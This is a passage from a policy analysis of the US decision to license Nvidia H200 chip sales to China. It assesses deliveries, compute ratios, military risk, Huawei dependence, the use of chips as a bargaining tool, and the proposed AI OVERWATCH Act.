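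After meeting Trump again on December 3, 2025, Huang told reporters he was unsure whether China would accept the H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Five days later, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip and that the government would take 25%. American law bars taxes on exports, so the chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government screens them and collects its share as an import tariff, according to Stocktwits' *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* (2025). In January 2026, BIS changed its licensing policy to match.

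Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. But deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted that most of each allowance still had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run that many chips.

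| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| American licenses, if all ten buyers have the largest allowance | 1,000,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Most that Beijing was reportedly willing to admit, July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Entered China under license by November 2026 | about 40,000 |

The last figure is Grunewald's estimate. It fits with AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story in which an unnamed source says several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. The two figures above the estimate come from the same story.

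On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ended October 25 but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Her figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If an H200 costs $30,000, $2.4 billion buys 80,000, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales yet, or Reuters' two sources may have overstated the number. The calculations below therefore treat 600,000 as a possibility and 40,000 as the best estimate of what China has received.

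### What each chip can do

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| 8-bit calculations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes |
| Memory speed | 4.0 terabytes per second | 4.8 terabytes per second |
| Speed of links to other chips | 900 gigabytes per second | 900 gigabytes per second |
| H100-equivalents | 0.15 | 1 |

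Training depends mostly on calculation speed. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as the H200 for this purpose. A company could repeat the run in just under 12 days with 10,000 H200s, or in about 78 days with 10,000 H20s, if both chips reached the same fraction of their top speed.

The H20 does much better at running a finished model. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. To write each piece of an answer, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20 can do that 57 times a second and the H200 69 times, so for a single user the H200 is only 20% faster. The gap widens when the chip reads long prompts or serves many users at once, because those tasks require more calculation.

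The April 2025 stop on H20 sales therefore mainly affected China's ability to run AI models for users, while the permission to sell the H200 mainly affected its ability to train them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the new policy shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This is a reduction by a factor of 6.7, which is also the ratio of the H200's calculating speed to the H20's. Comparing memory speeds would show a much smaller change.

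### Compute, the frontier lead and room to slow down

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the effect of sales on the compute ratio is easy to estimate. The table starts from a Chinese stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 and an American stock of about 15 million (75% of the world total). The last column shows how much further Chinese developers would get in a year, using Tadepalli's formula, in which research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.45.

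| H200s delivered | Addition to China's compute | American stock divided by Chinese stock | Extra Chinese progress in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.4 | none |
| 40,000 | 1.4% | 5.3 | 2 days |
| 200,000 | 7% | 5.0 | 12 days |
| 600,000 | 21% | 4.4 | 1 month |
| 1,000,000 | 36% | 3.9 | 1.8 months |

Judged by the aim of limiting China's compute, the sales have done slight harm so far and would do serious harm if Beijing let in everything Washington has licensed. The effect is somewhat smaller than the table shows, because both countries have added chips since early 2026. If both countries' stocks have grown two and a half times, 600,000 H200s would lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 5.4 to 4.9. But if Nvidia would otherwise have sold those chips to American companies, the sales also reduce the American stock.

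The figures in the progress column are much less certain. Tadepalli chose the exponent to describe an American company, and the formula assumes that Chinese companies use the new chips for research in the same proportion as their old ones. A few laboratories would also get most of the chips. An additional 10,000 H200s matter little to China as a whole but could double a small developer's training compute.

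The H200 sales can't explain how close Chinese models were to the American frontier in the summer of 2026, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. Any effect on the frontier lead will show up in models from 2027, and analysts will have to separate it from the effects of the remote-access rule.

The sales are also a loss for those who want a lead so that American developers can slow down for safety, because China can keep using the chips at full speed during an American slowdown. If the United States had an eight-month lead and slowed to half speed, China would catch up in 16 months. If 600,000 H200s made Chinese research 9% faster, China would catch up in 13.5 months, and American developers would gain a little under seven months for safety work instead of eight. With 40,000 chips, they would lose only a few days.

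### Military uses

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in her opening statement at its December 3 hearing that no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has given two reasons not to worry about this. In late 2025 he argued that the Chinese military would avoid American chips for its own security. In May 2026 he said China had "more than ample" technology for national security (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*).

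Procurement records show that the PLA has asked for American chips in hundreds of tenders, which contradicts the claim that it avoids them. The claim that it has enough is harder to dismiss, because even without the H200 licenses, the PLA could probably obtain the small numbers it asks for.

The licensed sales are therefore unlikely to matter much as a direct source of military chips, especially because the known buyers are large internet companies that BIS has vetted. They matter more if they improve those companies' models. The PLA has asked suppliers for tools based on Alibaba's Qwen, and Alibaba is one of the licensed buyers. Nobody outside these companies can say whether 10,000 more chips would make the next Qwen noticeably better at tasks such as finding weaknesses in American networks.

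### Whether sales keep China dependent

Lutnick's argument holds only if Chinese developers buy American chips in large numbers and write their software for them. This must then leave Huawei with fewer customers and less money than it would otherwise have had. Finally, Chinese developers must find it hard to switch later, even when Chinese chips are nearly as good.

A seller can't create dependence when the buyer's government anticipates this and can block the purchase, as Beijing has done. After Washington allowed the H20 again, Chinese officials told companies not to buy it. After Washington allowed the H200, they held most of the chips in Hong Kong. Lutnick himself said H200 sales were missing because Chinese officials were "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry", according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*.

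Lutnick's use of the word "addicted" may have made things worse, but it probably affected when Chinese officials acted, and how publicly, more than what they wanted. The word was bound to recall the opium trade that Britain forced on China in the 19th century. But Beijing had set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign chip equipment, and it had already seen Washington cut off ZTE and Huawei and then block H20 sales.

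In July 2026, Beijing reportedly set limits on buying H200s. Officials said that companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could get permission to buy some for training, but wanted them to use Chinese processors first for running models. So Beijing accepts some dependence on US chips for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, but resists it for running models, where Huawei's are a decent substitute. As AI spreads, most customers are likely to need chips for running models, so this policy reserves the larger market for Chinese suppliers.

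Chinese companies want more American chips than Beijing admits. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Reuters also reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders are the best evidence for Lutnick's argument, because they suggest that the companies want to stay with Nvidia and its software even when they can't get its stronger chips. But the orders may not all be delivered, and Beijing could block these cards too.

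A defender of the sales can argue that Lutnick's policy came too late to be a fair test. Huang has said Nvidia held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and Beijing might have tolerated that share if Washington had never restricted the chips. Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* quotes a Counterpoint Research analyst who said in December 2025 that "the strategic train has already left the station". If the analyst is right, the failure counts against the earlier controls as much as against the sales, and resuming sales now won't bring back the old dependence.

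Huang said the policy had "already largely backfired" and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. That seems to conflict with IDC's figure of 34% for the first half of 2026. He may have been counting only new licensed sales of Nvidia's data center chips.

### American sales and the cost to Nvidia

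If the aim is for the world to use American technology, every H200 sold in China is a small gain. Rebecca Grant, the Lexington Institute analyst who defended the December decision on television, said that China was getting only "the second, third, or fourth-best chips" and that American companies had to make sales to dominate the world market. But all 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would provide less than 3% of the compute that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and the 40,000 delivered provide about 0.2%. China would have to buy far more to change the American share of the world chip market. If the chips help Alibaba win foreign users for its models, the American share of the model market could fall while the American share of the chip market rises.

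Money matters more to Nvidia than market share does. A 25% tariff on quarterly sales of $2.4 billion would bring the government up to $600 million, depending on how customs officials value the chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Harvey Jones, who became the first chair of Nvidia's board in November, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

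If an H20 sells for $12,000, Nvidia gives up $80,000 in sales for every H100-equivalent withheld from China, because an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 for training. For an H200 at $30,000, the figure is $30,000. By this measure, stopping H20 sales was an expensive way to limit Chinese training. It looks much cheaper as a way to limit how many users Chinese companies can serve, since an H20 is about as useful as an H100 for that purpose.

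Withholding the H20 was also costly because Nvidia had made it for China and could sell few of them elsewhere, so stopping sales led to a write-down. American companies also use the H200, so Nvidia can redirect at least some of those chips, and the memory and factory time that go into them. A ban on H200 sales to China therefore costs less than the lost Chinese revenue, as long as other customers are waiting.

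### The verdicts

| Aim | Verdict on the sales | Main fact behind it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a long frontier lead | Almost no harm so far; perhaps a month a year at 600,000 chips | The first H200s arrived in August 2026, after Kimi K3 | High for the past, low for the size of any future effect |
| Limit China's compute stock | Slight harm so far; serious harm at 600,000 chips | 40,000 H200s add 1.4% to China's compute, 600,000 add 21% | High that it rises, medium on how much |
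| Limit Chinese military AI | Little direct harm; some possible harm through better commercial models | Military orders are small, but the PLA adopts models from licensed buyers | Low, because outsiders can't trace what the chips are used for |
| Hold down Huawei's share | Little benefit | Huawei sells all it can make, and Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia's chips | Medium; it could change if Huawei's output outgrows demand |
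| Raise the world share of American technology | A very small gain | 600,000 H200s are under 3% of Nvidia's output for 2026 | High for chips, low for models |
| Keep room to slow down | Harm, though small so far | A chip in China keeps working when American developers slow down | Medium on the direction, low on the number of months |

Most of these verdicts are mild because Beijing blocked so many of the chips. American officials who wanted to limit Chinese compute can't take credit for that. Washington was willing to allow sales of up to a million H200s, so the policy was much riskier for the compute and frontier aims than the deliveries suggest. It could also have produced more American sales than it did.

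### Disputes about facts and disputes about aims

The most important factual dispute is whether American chips replace Huawei's or add to them. The table shows how the effect of 100,000 H200s, in H100-equivalents, changes with the share of them that replace Huawei chips the buyers would otherwise have bought. These figures apply if Huawei can't sell those chips to anyone else.

| Share that replaces Huawei chips | Added to China's compute | Huawei sales lost |
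|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0 |
| Half | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| All | 0 | 100,000 |

The aims of containing Huawei and limiting China's compute conflict less over H200 sales than the public argument suggests, because the case for the sales under either aim depends largely on how many of the H200s would replace Huawei chips. If all of them did, the sales would hurt Huawei and leave China with no more compute than before, so supporters of either aim could accept them. If none did, the sales would add to China's compute without hurting Huawei, so supporters of either aim should oppose them.

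In 2026, Huawei can't keep up with orders and the price of H200 servers has tripled, which suggests that H200s are replacing very few Huawei chips. Falling prices or unsold stock at Huawei soon after a large delivery of H200s would be good evidence that they were, but nobody has reported either.

In May, Huang said that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips because it has enough of its own. If he is right, replacement is more likely, but his claim is hard to reconcile with the prices that Chinese buyers pay.

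Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. The first principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Banking Committee is that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said at the same hearing that the race "is not simply about market share" and spoke of preserving American sovereignty and dominance. Huang and Scott could agree that a shipment would earn Nvidia $3 billion and add 100,000 H100-equivalents to China's stock, and still disagree about whether to allow it.

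Huang's second principle is that America should have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. A large sale that cuts the US advantage from 5.4 times China's compute to 3.9 times can meet that condition, because the United States still has more chips than China. The same sale fails the stricter aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), formerly the National Security Council's senior director for technology, describes export controls as important to preserving America's technological, economic and national-security advantages together. Controls on chipmaking tools may well preserve all three, but withholding the H200 protects a lead in compute at some cost to an American company.

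### Chips as a bargaining tool

Some people judge the sales by what Washington got in return. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets, and has restricted their export. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of the talks about those magnets. Washington also permitted H200 sales after trade negotiations and a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

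The case for bargaining with chips is strongest when a control is losing its value anyway. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips and falls further behind every year. Smugglers also bring restricted chips into China. If a control will lose much of its benefit within two or three years, the United States may do better to trade it now for something it needs, such as a steady supply of magnets.

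When the aim is to trade a control for concessions, success requires the United States to get something that is worth more than the control and that China would not otherwise have given up. China must also keep its side of the deal. The H20 decision does poorly by that standard. In October 2025, less than three months after the reversal, Beijing announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. It suspended them after Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, but the two governments also discussed tariffs and other restrictions, so the suspension is weak evidence of what concessions chip sales can win.

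A concession also gains little if the other side doesn't want it. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests that it would not give up much to get more of them, though it may have been holding out for Blackwell chips or trying to hide how much Chinese companies need the H200s. Under such a deal, China could also stop shipping magnets after receiving chips that the United States can't take back.

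Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that allies that make chipmaking tools, such as the Netherlands and Japan, need a stable American policy to follow, and Washington has loosened some controls while Congress pushed to tighten others. An ally that gives up sales to China for security has reason to feel misled if Washington then trades away a similar restriction for magnets. The article also questions whether chips are a lasting chokepoint, since developers can improve their models with better algorithms. If they are not, the United States should expect to get less for a chip concession over time, which is as much an argument for bargaining early as for not bargaining.

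The bargaining aim also conflicts with the security aims, and better intelligence or enforcement can't fix that. A control is useful in a negotiation only if Washington is prepared to lift it, but people who think Chinese access to the H200 endangers the United States don't want it lifted, whatever China offers in return. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on this when he met Xi in September 2026.

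### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take part of this choice away from the president. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- The ban on exporting the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern stays in force for 18 months.
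- Before it licenses less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department must certify to Congress that the exports won't reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break the rules on who may use the chips and for what, or help unauthorized parties gain remote access.
- Exporters need licenses for these chips, and the department can't give blanket approvals.
- The department must write a strategy for winning the AI race against China.

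Congress would also have 30 days to block a license, according to Faisal. The bill would still allow H200 sales case by case, as the January rule does, but would make each sale slower and easier to stop.

For bargaining, the 18-month ban matters most. Trump could no longer offer Blackwell chips to Xi during that time without going back to Congress. That makes a bad deal less likely, but also rules out a good one. The ban may also help American negotiators, who could refuse a Chinese request by pointing to a law they can't change.

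A year earlier, Nvidia fought a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China. Banks said in December that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Congress left the act out of that year's final defense bill, but the administration put its core principles into the January rule, and Huang now accepts in his statement to the Senate that American buyers should come first. The politics changed in November 2026, after reports linked Huang to a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a consensus was developing for limits on chip exports to China.

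Banks says the race will decide "the future of global military superiority", but the certification is mostly about protecting American supply and keeping chips from the wrong users. A sale of 600,000 H200s to Alibaba and ByteDance could meet those requirements if American buyers had enough chips and the two companies followed the rules, yet China would have a fifth more compute than it had in early 2026. The bill's main provisions don't include a limit on the total number of chips, which would be needed to prevent that increase. They also don't require evidence that the buyers would otherwise have bought Huawei's chips, which an official who wanted to weaken Huawei would need.
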